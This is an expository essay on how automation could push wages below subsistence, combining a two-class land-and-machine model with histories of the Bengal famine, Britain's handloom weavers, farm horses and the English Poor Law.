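As before, 50 of the 100 people own all 300 units of land, and nobody can work on less than 1 unit of food a day. Firms can now also use machines, each of which does one person's work and costs *c* units of food a day to run and replace. If *c* is above 1, landless workers are cheaper and firms use no machines. If *c* is below 1, firms add machines until another one would add only *c* to output, so the going rate for a day's work is also *c*.

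At that rate no landless person can get a job, and the 25 who had jobs lose them. A landless person needs 1 unit of food to be able to work, and no employer will pay 1 for what a machine does for less. Landowners keep working, since they can eat from their rent and treat any wage as extra.

At *c* = 0.5, firms use 250 machines alongside the 50 landowners. Output doubles from 150 to 300, and the machines cost 125, which leaves 175. Net output per person rises from 1.5 to 1.75, but the landowners get all of it. Each earns 0.5 from work and 3 from rent. The share of people without work rises from a quarter to a half.

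Machines that are only slightly cheaper than people make this economy poorer. At *c* = 0.9, firms use 43 machines and net output falls from 150 to 128, although landowners' total income rises from 125 to 128. Output falls because the wages firms used to pay landless workers also fed those workers, while spending on machines feeds nobody. Net output returns to 150 only when *c* falls to about 0.63.

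Falling wages would normally slow this process because, as *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) notes, firms save less by automating a job when pay is lower. Landless people in the example can't slow automation this way because they can't work for a wage below 1. Landowners can accept less, but their wages end up no higher than the cost of using machines instead.

One objection to the nutrition theory was that Indian laborers earned well over the cost of their food. That objection would no longer apply if machines pushed wages below that cost. A landless person could not live on such wages, even if eating more did little to raise their productivity.

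### Why sharing the land stops paying for itself

Without machines, dividing the land equally raises output by about 15 percent. With machines, the gain depends on what they cost:

| Daily cost of a machine | People without work, unequal land | Net output, unequal land | Net output, equal land | Gain from equal land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 25 | 150 | 173 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 128 | 173 | 35% |
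| 0.5 | 50 | 175 | 200 | 14% |
| 0.25 | 50 | 312.5 | 325 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 755 | 760 | 0.7% |

The gain is largest when machines have just become cheaper than landless workers. At *c* = 0.9, equal ownership would let all 100 people work for 0.87, and firms would not need any machines.

After that the gain shrinks quickly. Each person who becomes fit to work saves the economy only the cost of one machine, *c*. Fifty people add 25 units a day when a machine costs 0.5, but only 5 units when it costs 0.1, and by then the economy is several times larger.

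The argument that feeding the poor enables them to produce enough to cover the food therefore weakens as machines get cheaper. In the original economy, the 25 people without jobs could have produced nearly as much as they ate. At *c* = 0.1, the 50 landless people would eat 50 units and add only 5 to output.

However, the landowners could more easily afford to make up the difference, which would take 14 percent of their income at *c* = 0.5, 6 percent at *c* = 0.1, and less than 1 percent at *c* = 0.01. To support everyone, they would need some reason other than the work they got in return, such as a sense of duty or a fear of unrest.

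### What plays the part of food for a modern worker?

Few workers in rich countries are too hungry to do their jobs. But people need other things before they can do useful work, and it matters whether the worker or the employer pays for them.

Workers usually pay for housing within reach of the job, and often for some of their training and medical care. These costs work much like food in the model. Suppose a job in an expensive city pays $50 a day, a room nearby costs $40, and food and other necessities cost $20. A tenant cannot live on that wage, and one who moves to a cheaper region can't get to work. A person who owns a flat in the city can take the job, just as the landowners could, without being any better at it.

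Besides wages, employers pay for supervision, equipment and legal liability for accidents that workers cause. If these cost $40 a day per worker and a machine does the same job for $30 in total, an applicant who offered to work for nothing would still be too expensive. Owning a flat would not help the applicant get this job, though it would make it easier to live without work.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) includes costs of this kind in a model of a firm that divides tasks between people and AI agents. A human worker's cost covers education, experience and accumulated knowledge, and a multiplier accounts for the cost of coordinating people. In the model, the firm should use only AI once the cheapest suitable AI costs no more than the cheapest suitable person, after adjusting for risk. Whether firms reach that point depends heavily on the model's assumptions, including that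 coordinating AI agents multiplies costs by no more than coordinating people does. That assumption may be wrong for a firm whose agents need constant checking.

AI also has fixed costs. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) includes among them the engineers a firm needs to develop and maintain a model for its own field, and finds that automating only part of a task can be the better choice. A single machine cost *c* doesn't show how the cost per task depends on the number of tasks. A system that costs $200,000 to set up adds $2 to the cost of each task if it does 100,000 of them, but $200 if it does 1,000. People might therefore keep rare or unusual jobs for longer, unless one general system can do many such jobs without much adaptation.

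### Where the comparison breaks down

Food is a much bigger part of the economy in the example than in any rich country, because each person needs 1 unit a day and output per person is only 1.5. Korinek's rough figure for a worker's wage in the industrial era is 20 times subsistence. If a machine did that worker's job for half the pay, the wage would fall to ten times subsistence. Workers would be excluded as in the example only if the machine cost less than a twentieth of their current pay.

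Necessities might also get cheaper. Because *c* measures the cost of a machine in food, cheaper food raises *c*. If a machine costs $2 a day and better farming cuts the price of a day's food from $4 to $1, *c* rises from 0.5 to 2 and landless people can compete again. The earlier example assumes that machine work gets cheaper faster than food does.

Displaced workers may find other jobs too. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which the workers whom AI can replace all move into producing AI, where they earn what they add to output. That move would not help them for long if machines could also build AI.

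The most important difference may be that many people in rich countries own a home or have a pension. In the example, a small amount of property is enough. At *c* = 0.1, someone with 0.36 units of land, about an eighth of an equal share, would collect 0.9 in rent and could earn the other 0.1 by working. A modest pension would have the same effect.

But ownership of the assets that would gain most from automation is very concentrated. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares Gini coefficients, which are 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The ability to work is spread much more evenly, since everyone has one brain. These figures suggest that relatively few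 people could live on dividends, though they don't measure how many have too little to live on.

Growiec and colleagues expect nearly all income to go eventually to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. They therefore argue that only policies that spread the ownership of this capital, or the income from it, would lastingly reduce inequality. This argument for sharing doesn't depend on making the poor more productive. They deliberately leave open whether a society should want less inequality.

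A whole country could end up in the position of the landless. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality among a country's residents is the same whether the income from AI goes to foreign owners or to AI systems that nobody controls, because in either case it is not available to the residents.

### A vanishing share with rising pay

Debraj Ray has also studied automation, with a more hopeful conclusion about wages. In *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* (2021), he and Dilip Mookherjee show that labor's share of income can fall toward zero while real wages rise without limit.

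This can happen without any new inventions. An investor can keep buying copies of a machine, but a worker can't acquire a second body and gains less and less from more training in the same job. As capital accumulates, people become scarce relative to machines and wages rise, which gives firms a reason to automate more work.

The result depends on what Ray and Mookherjee call self-replication, which means that robots, together with other machines, can make more robots than they use up. In their simplest example, one worker with unlimited machinery can produce up to 2 units of robot services. A robot that does 40 percent of a person's work could produce at most 0.8 units, which is less than the 1 unit it supplies. People remain necessary, and labor keeps half of all income. A robot that does 60 percent of a person's work could produce up to 1.2 units, so robots can multiply without human help.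 If some households also save enough, the economy grows forever and labor's share goes to zero.

Wages have a ceiling in this simple example, much like the cap in Restrepo's model. In the general version, wages can grow without limit if workers can retrain at a reasonable cost and there is always some work in which people become more and more valuable relative to robots as fewer people do it. If a person's value relative to a robot has an upper limit across all jobs, wages do too.

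Demand for things that only people can make might not preserve labor's share of income. Ray and Mookherjee consider live music and handmade pottery, which become expensive as wages rise. If customers switch enough of their spending to cheaper goods, labor's share still disappears. It survives if people spend a growing share of their income on human work as they get richer. Suppose people with modest incomes divide their spending equally among 100 goods, 10 of them automated, and much richer people later divide theirs equally among 10,000 goods, 100 of them automated. The number of automated goods has grown tenfold, but their share of spending has fallen from 10 percent to 1 percent. Ray and Mookherjee cite some evidence that higher incomes do shift spending toward labor-intensive goods, but they see no reason why this shift must be large enough to preserve labor's share.

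They also discuss Caselli and Manning's 2019 result that if technology makes every good cheaper to produce at existing wages and other input prices, the real wage of at least one type of worker must rise. The average real wage rises if investment goods get cheaper faster than consumer goods. Neither conclusion holds in the two-class example, because its land is scarce and the landowners collect the gains as higher rent.

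Ray and Mookherjee's model has no such land. The economy can produce more of everything in the model except human labor. They also assume that everyone can earn a small income from a subsistence activity, which keeps wages above zero. Nobody in their economy can be too poor to work, so their results do not rule out the kind of exclusion that Ray studied with Dasgupta. Their results also do not cover how income is divided among individuals, which depends on who owns the capital.

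In his lecture slides *Functional Inequality*, Ray half-jokingly calls the vanishing labor share a fundamental law of capitalism. He concedes that the law isn't testable but finds it useful for organizing thought. A labor share that approaches zero in the distant future could still be large for centuries.

### Losing income without losing a job

People who own nothing can become poorer even if they all stay employed. *Exclusion and the growth of AI technology* (2024) models a small trading economy in which unskilled workers own no capital or land and do not use digital goods. Unskilled labor and land produce two things the country does not trade, such as household services and food that is costly to ship. Skilled workers and ordinary capital produce digital goods and an export such as films. AI capital can also produce digital goods by itself, as a driverless taxi can carry passengers without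 a driver.

When the amount of AI capital grows, its owners become richer and spend more on local goods, which raises the price of one of them. The effect on unskilled wages depends on how much land and labor that good requires. If the owners want more beef, which takes a lot of pasture and few workers, producers shift from housekeeping to cattle. Cattle farming needs more land and fewer workers than housekeeping releases, so rents rise and unskilled wages fall until everyone has a job again. If the owners want more housekeepers instead, unskilled wages rise and landowners lose.

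In the first case, the unskilled lose income even though AI has not taken over any of their work. Skilled workers neither gain nor lose, because world prices fix their pay. The model has no subsistence requirement, so the unskilled wage can fall below the cost of food. It also contains no estimate of how large the fall would be or which case is more likely, so *Exclusion and the growth of AI technology* calls for tests against data.

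The model assumes that unskilled workers do not use digital goods, so cheaper digital goods would not make up for their loss. This assumption is extreme for a rich country but less so elsewhere. In the 46 least developed countries, only 36 percent of people used the internet in 2022. Another 17 percent had no broadband signal, and the remaining 47 percent had one but were not online, most often because they did not know what the internet was.

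## What happened when earnings stopped buying enough food?

Pay has fallen below the cost of living before. In Bengal in 1943, farm laborers starved when a day's wage bought a quarter as much rice as it had 17 months earlier. Britain's handloom weavers lost most of their earnings over about 25 years, partly to machines. Similarly, American farmers stopped keeping most of their horses once a horse's work was worth less than its upkeep.

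### Starving without losing anything

*Poverty and Famines* (Sen, 1981) explains starvation in terms of what people can legally obtain. A person's endowment is what they own, including their ability to work. They can get other goods by selling what they own, using it to produce things, or claiming state benefits. Their entitlement is the set of all combinations of goods they could get in these ways, and they starve if no combination includes enough food.

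For a person with only one thing to sell, the most food they can buy is

food = amount sold × its price ÷ the price of food

A laborer who works 20 days a month at $3 a day and pays $1 a pound for rice can buy 60 pounds. If he finds only 10 days of work, or the wage halves, or rice doubles in price, he can buy only 30, even though he still owns everything he owned before.

Two people with the same endowment can face very different risks. Sen compares a landless laborer with a landless sharecropper, who farms someone else's field for part of the harvest. Both own only their ability to work, but the sharecropper receives rice, which he can eat whatever it costs, while the laborer receives money, which buys less rice when the price rises.

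Sen's approach does not cover looting or people who could get food but do not eat it. It also explains starvation better than it explains famine deaths, because epidemics cause many of them.

### What a day's work bought in Bengal

The official inquiry into the Bengal famine put the number of deaths at about 1.5 million. Sen calculates that the inquiry's own method, properly applied, gives about 3 million.

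He reconstructed farm laborers' pay from the log books of a farm and a dairy in Birbhum, a district in western Bengal. A seer is about two pounds, and the last column follows from the other two:

| | Daily wage (rupees) | Price of a seer of rice (rupees) | Rice a day's wage bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 5.4 lb |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 2.1 lb |
| January 1943 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 3.8 lb |
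| May 1943 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.3 lb |
| August 1943 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.7 lb |
| December 1943 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 4.3 lb |

Money wages in Bengal rose by 35 percent between December 1941 and May 1943, but the price of rice rose more than fivefold. In a normal year, Bengal grew about a pound of rice a day for each adult man or equivalent, which was barely enough to live on, according to *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'* (Ó Gráda 2010). By that measure, a day's pay in May 1943 could feed the laborer but not a family as well, and he earned nothing on days without work.

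Laborers normally earned much of their year's income at planting and harvest. Rice prices nearly tripled between the January 1943 harvest and May, but the harvest wage had not been set to allow for this. Rice had cost about the same in 1941 as in 1914, so neither workers nor employers were used to adjusting wages for inflation.

Sen traces the inflation largely to the Second World War. The government paid for military construction in Bengal partly by printing money, and the people who earned that money bid up the price of food. Most farm laborers did not benefit from the boom, and there were too many of them to hold out for higher pay.

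Other trades suffered too. By the summer of 1943, what a village barber earned from a haircut bought less than a fifth as much rice as in December 1941. Hungry people also spent less on haircuts, fish and milk, which spread the distress to those who sold them. The army, fearing a Japanese invasion, had also removed larger boats from much of the river country, which hurt fishermen further.

A survey of 386 villages led by the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis recorded how many families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944:

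| Family's occupation | Became destitute |
|---|---|
| Fishing | 9.6% |
| Transport | 6.0% |
| Farm labor | 4.6% |
| Crafts | 3.8% |
| Trade | 2.2% |
| Peasant farming and sharecropping | 1.3% |

The figure for transport comes from a small sample. The survey may also understate the damage, since it took place after the famine, when some families had disappeared. Another survey, of five villages in the Faridpur district, found that 40 percent of farm laborers' families had been "wiped off" during 1943, compared with 6 percent of peasants' and sharecroppers' families.

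### Was there enough rice?

Sen's more controversial claim is that Bengal had almost as much food as usual. By his figures, the rice supply in 1943 was about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years. Including wheat and allowing for population growth, he calculates that there was about 9 percent more food per person than in 1941, when there was no famine. In *Ingredients of Famine Analysis* (Sen, 1981), he argues that famines often occur without a significant fall in food per person.

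In *The causes of famine*, Bowbrick (1986) attacks both Sen's theory and the statistics behind it. In one part, *Professor Sen's version*, Bowbrick points out that the crop figures were forecasts rather than measurements of the harvest. Officials had guessed the area planted and the likely yield while the rice was still growing, so the forecasts could not fully reflect the damage from a cyclone in October 1942. In another part, *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, Bowbrick asks how good wages for a few hundred thousand factory workers could have raised the price of grain at least fourfold for 60 million people.

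*Drought and Famine in India, 1870-2016* uses reconstructed soil moisture to link five of the period's six major Indian famines to drought. The exception is the famine of 1943. This does not confirm Sen's account, because crops can fail without drought. The suspected causes of crop loss in 1942 were a cyclone, floods and a fungus.

Ó Gráda looks instead for the rice that Sen believed farmers and traders were holding back. Over two days in August 1943, the authorities sent 2,850 officers to inspect 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighboring Howrah, and they found almost no hoards. Only 43 of the 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering that July involved rice. Prices fell after the next harvest, but by less than Ó Gráda would expect if traders had been releasing large hidden stocks.

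Ó Gráda concludes that Bengal had a real food shortage, though nobody can measure it accurately. One rice merchant put it at a million tons, about a tenth of what the province needed. Ó Gráda thinks Bengal might have coped with this in peacetime. But in 1943, neighboring provinces restricted food exports, and the British war cabinet refused to divert enough ships to bring grain.

The Bengal famine is therefore a doubtful example of starvation amid normal supplies. But Sen's explanation of who starved does not depend on the exact size of the harvest. When rice became scarce and expensive, people who grew it could eat some of their crop, while people who lived by selling work or services had to buy rice.

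The location of the deaths also supports part of his argument. The 1942 harvest fell most in western Bengal, yet nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths were in the east. Ó Gráda finds that, across 24 districts, the fall in farm output explains little about where death rates rose most. The east normally relied on rice from elsewhere, which the market failed to deliver.

### Whom the authorities fed

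Help went first to people whose work the government needed. Calcutta produced more than half of India's war goods. Starting in August 1942, employers and the government guaranteed food to more than a million workers in the city and their dependents. To supply the city, the government bought rice in the countryside, which pushed up prices there.

Villagers without money walked to Calcutta, where at first only charities fed them. The government accepted responsibility for feeding them in August 1943, long after the distress had begun. By October, at least 100,000 sick and starving migrants were in the city, and a new law allowed officials to remove them to camps outside it.

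India's Famine Code required officials to organize public works and relief once they declared a famine. Bengal's governor never declared one, explaining that the province lacked the food for the rations the code required. Sen agrees that relief needed more food from outside the province, though he denies that a large shortage caused the famine. Paying hungry people to work would have raised food prices further unless the government also had grain to sell or distribute.

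The government also looked for the wrong thing. It repeatedly compared the harvest with the population's needs and found a gap that seemed manageable. A record of how much food a day's wage bought would have given a much earlier warning. In Birbhum, that amount was already down more than 60 percent in November 1942, months before mass starvation.

In 1943, Bengal harvested the largest rice crop in its history while laborers were dying or leaving in search of food. Sen finds this remarkable but declines to treat it as a test of whether the province had more workers than it needed.

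### The handloom weavers

The decline of handloom weaving in Britain was slower and involved machines directly. In the late eighteenth century, spinning machines made cotton yarn cheap and plentiful, and weavers working at home were in great demand. A cotton weaver could earn more than 20 shillings a week around 1805. This fell to about 8 shillings by 1820 and about 6 by the early 1830s. Food became cheaper after the Napoleonic Wars, so real earnings fell less than money wages, but probably still by more than half.

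The power loom cannot explain the early part of the fall. By the usual estimates, Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, compared with some 240,000 handloom weavers in the cotton trade. The historian Duncan Bythell emphasized that plain weaving was easy to learn. High pay had drawn in many newcomers, who competed for work when trade was bad.

Power looms, which numbered about 100,000 by 1833 and 250,000 by 1850, then kept pay from recovering. A handloom weaver could still sell cloth, but only at the factory's price, much as the cost of a machine caps wages in the models above.

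At first, weavers accepted lower pay rather than leave the trade. There were about as many weavers in 1830 as in 1820, although their pay had fallen again. The number of weavers then dropped to roughly 120,000 by 1840 and 40,000 by 1850, and few were left in the 1860s. The worst of the fall in pay came before this drop, so job counts alone would not have shown it.

Older weavers had little reason to expect better work elsewhere. Factories mostly hired women and young people to tend power looms, and a middle-aged man's skill was worth little in another trade. Weaving at home also let a family work together and avoid factory discipline. Much of the decline happened because young people stopped entering the trade.

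Albrecht cites research by James Bessen, who found that power looms made cloth so cheap that people bought far more of it, and total textile employment rose for decades. This growth helped the weavers' children much more than the weavers. Parliament investigated the weavers' poverty in the 1830s but rejected proposals to regulate their pay, so those who could not live on their earnings depended on relatives, other work or poor relief.

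### Horses and tractors

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief used horses to illustrate what technology might do to workers. Farms, transport and armies still depended on horses in 1910, after decades of rapid invention, but hardly needed them by 1960. Albrecht reports that the United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960, only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms.

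Earlier inventions had been good for horses. *Learning more from horse employment history* gives the example of English canals, where a horse could pull 50 times as much in a barge as in a cart. Railways destroyed some horses' jobs. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

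The essay also uses an example to show why comparative advantage did not save horses from the tractor. In a day, a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles, while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A farmer with one of each has 3 acres to plow. If the horse plows one of them, the tractor can haul an extra 10 ton-miles.

Plowing is therefore the right job for the horse. But if hauling earns 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds only $1 a day, and if it costs $1.20 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it.

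Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed. As farmers replaced their animals, they needed less hay, and its price halved between 1910 and 1930. A reader of the essay asked why cheaper hay did not save the horses, since an engine does not make a horse any weaker. The author suggested that other expenses mattered more, such as stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time. If so, cheap feed was not enough to keep horses employed. Cheap groceries may similarly not help a worker who cannot pay rent.

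Tractors took decades to replace horses and mules on American farms. Early tractors were huge and could plow but not work between rows of growing crops. A model introduced in 1924 could do both, and later improvements such as rubber tires made tractors useful for hauling. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, while only 5 percent had a tractor and no horses or mules.

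Farm output kept growing as farms used fewer working animals. According to *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, output per hour of human labor on American farms quadrupled between 1930 and 1960, while the number of working horses and mules fell from nearly 20 million to less than 3 million.

The number of horses and mules on American farms fell largely because farmers bred fewer replacements. In 1940, about 314,000 of the animals disappeared from farms, but federally inspected plants slaughtered only 19,000. Many farmers were attached to their old horses and kept them after buying a tractor.

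### Are people like horses?

Leontief's warning seemed to be coming true in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10 percent. Unemployment has mostly stayed well below that level since, and median real wages did not fall as he had feared, though they hardly rose for decades. This record is evidence against his timing, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if machines could do every job, since horses also did well until a general substitute for them arrived.

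People can own property and vote for public benefits, which are better reasons to doubt the comparison with horses. However, property and benefits protect people's incomes rather than their wages.

People can also learn new jobs, which might protect their wages. When trucks replaced horse-drawn wagons after the First World War, some wagon drivers became truck drivers. Younger drivers were much more likely to make this change than older ones. But retraining helps only if there is another job that machines cannot do more cheaply.

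People are also the economy's customers, and Albrecht bases his argument about services on this. Services have grown from less than half of American consumer spending in 1929 to about two-thirds today. He cites a study in which rising incomes, rather than changing prices, account for over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors. In experiments, buyers paid a premium of 44 percent for exclusive art made by a person and 21 percent for exclusive art generated by AI.

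Trammell has argued that this preference for human services might not keep labor's share of spending from shrinking. According to Albrecht, Trammell compares human services to original Coca-Cola, which once had half of the American soda market. Its share fell below a fifth as companies introduced new drinks, although many people still liked it. AI could similarly keep inventing things to buy that involve no human work.

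Wages could fall below subsistence while customers still spent a good deal on human work, if too many people were competing to provide it. Albrecht replies that people would be displaced as horses were only if no spending anywhere went to human workers. That condition is too strict, because horses were displaced without demand for them falling to zero. Some still race or give rides.

### What these cases can and cannot tell us

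Falling total output did not cause the loss of earnings in any of the three cases, though Bengal is a partial exception. People and animals became poorer or unwanted because what they supplied lost value relative to what they needed. Those with another claim on food, such as a share of the rice crop, fared better.

The Bengal famine shows how quickly people can die when wages stop buying enough food, but it was temporary. By December 1943, a laborer's daily wage in Birbhum had recovered enough to buy about four-fifths as much rice as two years earlier. Employers still needed farm workers, so lower rice prices could make wages livable again. If machines could do the same work for less than a subsistence wage, a good harvest might not restore livable wages.

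The weavers' trade never recovered, but other employers, including the factories that had taken over their work, still needed people. The weavers' experience is a better guide to what happens to middle-aged workers when one skill loses its value than to an economy in which every skill does.

Horses are the closest historical example of permanent redundancy, but they had no property and no legal claim on anyone. Sen thought such claims decided whether people starved. In 1981, when unemployment was high in Britain and America, he argued that social security, rather than average wealth, prevented widespread starvation there.

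## How did the English Poor Law support people who could not live on wages?

Acts of Parliament in 1597–98 and 1601 gave England's poor a legal claim on food by requiring every parish, the basic unit of local government, to tax property and spend the money on people who could not support themselves. This system, known as the Poor Law, lasted with many changes until 1948. From the 1790s until 1834, parishes also topped up the incomes of many workers whose wages were too low to live on.

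### Who paid, and who could claim

According to the economic historian George Boyer, the laws followed a fall of about 60 percent in the real wages of laborers and craftsmen over the sixteenth century, as prices rose much faster than money wages. The Crown had also closed the monasteries, which used to give to the poor. Four bad harvests in a row brought famine conditions in 1595–98, and Parliament wanted to prevent starvation and disorder.

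The 1601 act required officials called overseers to collect a compulsory tax, the poor rate, from the occupiers of land and houses. The overseers were also to give money to people too old or ill to work, find apprenticeships for poor children, and set able-bodied adults to work. Many parishes were slow to comply. Perhaps a third or more were regularly collecting the tax in 1660, and all were by 1700.

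People could claim relief only from the parish where they had a "settlement". An act of 1662 allowed a parish to send newcomers away within 40 days of their arrival if they seemed likely to need relief. From 1795, a parish had to wait until they asked for relief. Someone whose parish refused relief could appeal to a local magistrate, who could order the parish to pay. In 1795 the overseer of Ardleigh, in Essex, recorded giving John Lilly 5 shillings on such an order.

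Most recipients in the seventeenth century were elderly people, orphans, and widows with young children. They typically lived at home on a small weekly pension. About two-thirds of the money went to pensions, and the rest went to occasional help, often for men who were ill or out of work. *Welfare Reform, 1834* (Clark and Page, 2008) quotes a later list from Todenham, in Gloucestershire, where three infirm old men received about 3 shillings each, when an average laborer earned about 10 shillings a week.

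In Sen's terms, the Poor Law expanded people's entitlements, the goods they could legally obtain. A laborer whose wage no longer bought enough bread had a claim to parish support, regardless of what his work was worth.

### Topping up wages by the price of bread

By the 1790s, many farm laborers in southern England needed help even when they had work. Their real wages had fallen by about 19 percent since the late 1760s, and their wives and children were losing paid work such as spinning wool. Then poor harvests and a war that disrupted grain imports sharply raised the price of wheat.

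On May 6, 1795, magistrates meeting at Speenhamland, in Berkshire, adopted a scale of minimum weekly incomes that rose with the price of bread and the size of the family. When a loaf weighing about 8.7 pounds cost 1 shilling (12 pence), the scale allowed a man 3 shillings a week and each of his dependents 1 shilling and 6 pence. For every penny the loaf went up, the man got 3 pence more and each dependent 1 penny more.

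If the loaf cost 1 shilling and 4 pence, a man with a wife and two children was entitled to 4 shillings for himself and 1 shilling and 10 pence each for his wife and children, a total of 9 shillings and 6 pence. If he earned 8 shillings, the parish paid the remaining 1 shilling and 6 pence. In Korinek and Juelfs's notation, the parish set his other income *T* equal to *c*₀ − *w*, the cost of subsistence minus his wage.

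Parishes across much of southern England used scales like this, but usually only while food was expensive, as in 1795–96 and 1800–01. Child allowances lasted longer. In 1824 more than 90 percent of rural parishes in the southeast paid them, as Boyer (1989) reports in *Malthus Was Right After All*. The usual rate was 1 shilling and 6 pence a week for each child from the third, fourth or fifth onward, and each child's allowance added roughly 14 percent to a laborer's yearly earnings. Many parishes also supported farm workers who had no work in winter.

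In 1832–33, a couple with three children was guaranteed between 5.6 and 13.8 shillings a week, depending on where they lived. Clark and Page find that in 81 of 261 rural parishes, this guarantee was at least as high as a farm laborer's normal wage. In Stradbroke, Suffolk, the guarantee was 12.25 shillings and the wage was 8.

An ordinary wage often could not support a family by the parishes' own standard. That standard was probably more generous than Allen's bare-bones basket, so these wages were not necessarily below subsistence in the strict sense.

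### How much England spent

Relief cost a little under 1 percent of national income in 1696 and about 1 percent around 1750. It rose to 2.2 percent in 1803, peaked at 2.7 percent in 1818–20, and fell to 2 percent in 1831. About 11 percent of the population received relief in 1803, and about 9 percent did in each year from 1813 to 1815.

The share of people receiving relief varied widely by region. In 1802–03, parishes gave relief to 23 percent of the people in Sussex but less than 7 percent in Lancashire, where the textile industry offered other work. Between 1795 and 1834, England spent a significantly larger share of its income on relief than countries on the continent.

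### Did relief stop bad harvests from killing people?

England's last national famine was in the 1590s and its last regional one in the 1620s, according to Davenport (2024). Parish relief was spreading around that time, but the timing alone does not show that relief ended famine. In *Living Standards and Mortality since the Middle Ages*, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2010) try to measure how strongly deaths responded to falling real wages and when that response faded.

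For the period before the Black Death reached England in 1348, the evidence on deaths comes from 12,378 inheritances of land on the estates of the Bishops of Winchester. A 10 percent fall in real wages raised deaths among these tenants, most of them smallholders, by roughly 10 percent over two years. Deaths among nobles also rose when wages fell. Few people in either group would have died of starvation itself. Hungry people travelled in search of work or charity, catching and spreading diseases that also killed the rich.

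For later centuries, Kelly and Ó Gráda use burial records from several hundred parishes. They relate each year's change in burials to changes in national real wages over the same year and the three before it, allowing for the fact that a year of many deaths tends to be followed by one with fewer. The main effect usually came one or two years after wages fell. Adding their estimates for those two years gives the following:

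| Period | Rise in deaths after a 10 percent fall in real wages |
|---|---|
| 1540–1600 | 8.1% |
| 1601–1650 | 5.5% |
| 1651–1700 | 1.3% |
| 1701–1750 | 9.3% |
| 1751–1800 | 0.8% |

Kelly and Ó Gráda think the better explanation for the decline during the seventeenth century is poor relief, which the government began forcing parishes to provide in the 1620s. People could get this help only at home, so they had less reason to wander. Higher pay cannot explain the decline, because real wages were lower at the end of the century than in the late 1500s. London fits this account. The city made little serious effort at public relief until the 1720s, and falling wages continued to raise deaths there until about 1750, even though wages were more than 50 percent higher than elsewhere.

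The early eighteenth century fits less well. Relief spending per person was rising, but deaths responded to wages more strongly than in any other period in the table. Kelly and Ó Gráda blame epidemics around 1728–30 and 1740–42, which left more people unable to work than parishes could support. Their explanation is plausible, but the period is still a serious exception to an argument that depends mainly on timing. They also compare parishes and find that, in better-paid areas, deaths responded less to wages where relief was more generous. This comparison covers only 49 parishes, and its relief figures come from 1784, decades after the deaths.

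Food supplies may also have become more reliable. Campbell and Ó Gráda (2011), in *Harvest Shortfalls, Grain Prices, and Famines in Preindustrial England*, compare grain yields in 1268–1480 with those in 1750–1850. By about 1800, yields varied less from year to year and bad harvests raised prices less. Kelly and Ó Gráda accept that prices became steadier after 1600, but point out that wheat prices still changed by more than 10 percent in half of all years. Relief and steadier harvests probably both saved lives, but the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

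After harvests failed across northern Europe in 1799, Scandinavia came close to famine while England suffered only hardship. Malthus wanted to abolish the poor laws, but he wrote in 1800 that their "operation in the present scarcity has been advantageous to the country".

Relief may also have protected children who survived. Baten, Crayen and Voth find that people born in England during the Napoleonic Wars, when food was expensive, grew up with weaker number skills, especially in areas where grain was expensive and relief was limited.

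### Did relief lower wages and raise births?

Malthus objected mainly that relief created the poverty it was supposed to cure. He argued that if the parish fed every child, laborers would have no reason to delay marriage, and their larger families would push wages down.

A royal commission repeated this charge in its 1834 report, written by Nassau Senior and Edwin Chadwick, and added that relief made people work less. If a parish guaranteed a family 10 shillings a week, a man who earned 8 shillings would gain nothing by working harder to earn 9, because the parish would pay him a shilling less. He would also lose nothing if his employer cut his wage to 7, because the parish would make up the difference. Employers could therefore pay less at the taxpayers' expense.

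Most of the fall in southern wages came before the magistrates met at Speenhamland, and real wages then stayed roughly constant until 1824. This timing counts against the commission's view that the allowances caused low pay. They were more likely a response to it, though they could have helped to keep wages low. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (2003), by the sociologists Fred Block and Margaret Somers, similarly argues that critics blamed the allowances for rural poverty that had other causes, including falling prices after the Napoleonic Wars.

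Clark and Page checked whether relief had hidden costs by studying how rents in 2,207 rural parishes responded to the large cuts in relief that followed the commission's report. If relief had only moved money from landowners to the poor, each £1 cut should have raised rents by £1, since farmers who paid less tax could afford more rent. If relief had also made workers idle or discouraged investment, rents should have risen by more.

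With controls for county and other local differences, each £1 cut in relief raised rents by only about £0.25. Clark and Page think the most plausible explanation is that farmers had to raise wages to make up for the lost relief. If so, relief had lowered wages, as its critics said, but not workers' incomes. This conclusion is shaky because Clark and Page did not observe wages, and without the controls their estimate is about £1.04. But neither estimate suggests large hidden costs, and in the version they published in 2019 they report no evidence of the alleged social costs. Parishes with deep cuts also did not lose population, which they should have if relief had been keeping surplus workers in the countryside.

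The evidence on births is more divided. Boyer compared 214 southeastern parishes in 1826–30, adjusting for income, housing, population density and infant deaths. Birth rates were 25 percent higher in parishes that paid allowances from the third child than in parishes that paid none, and 17 percent higher in those that paid from the fourth. He also tested whether parishes had adopted allowances because they already had many children, and found no sign that they had.

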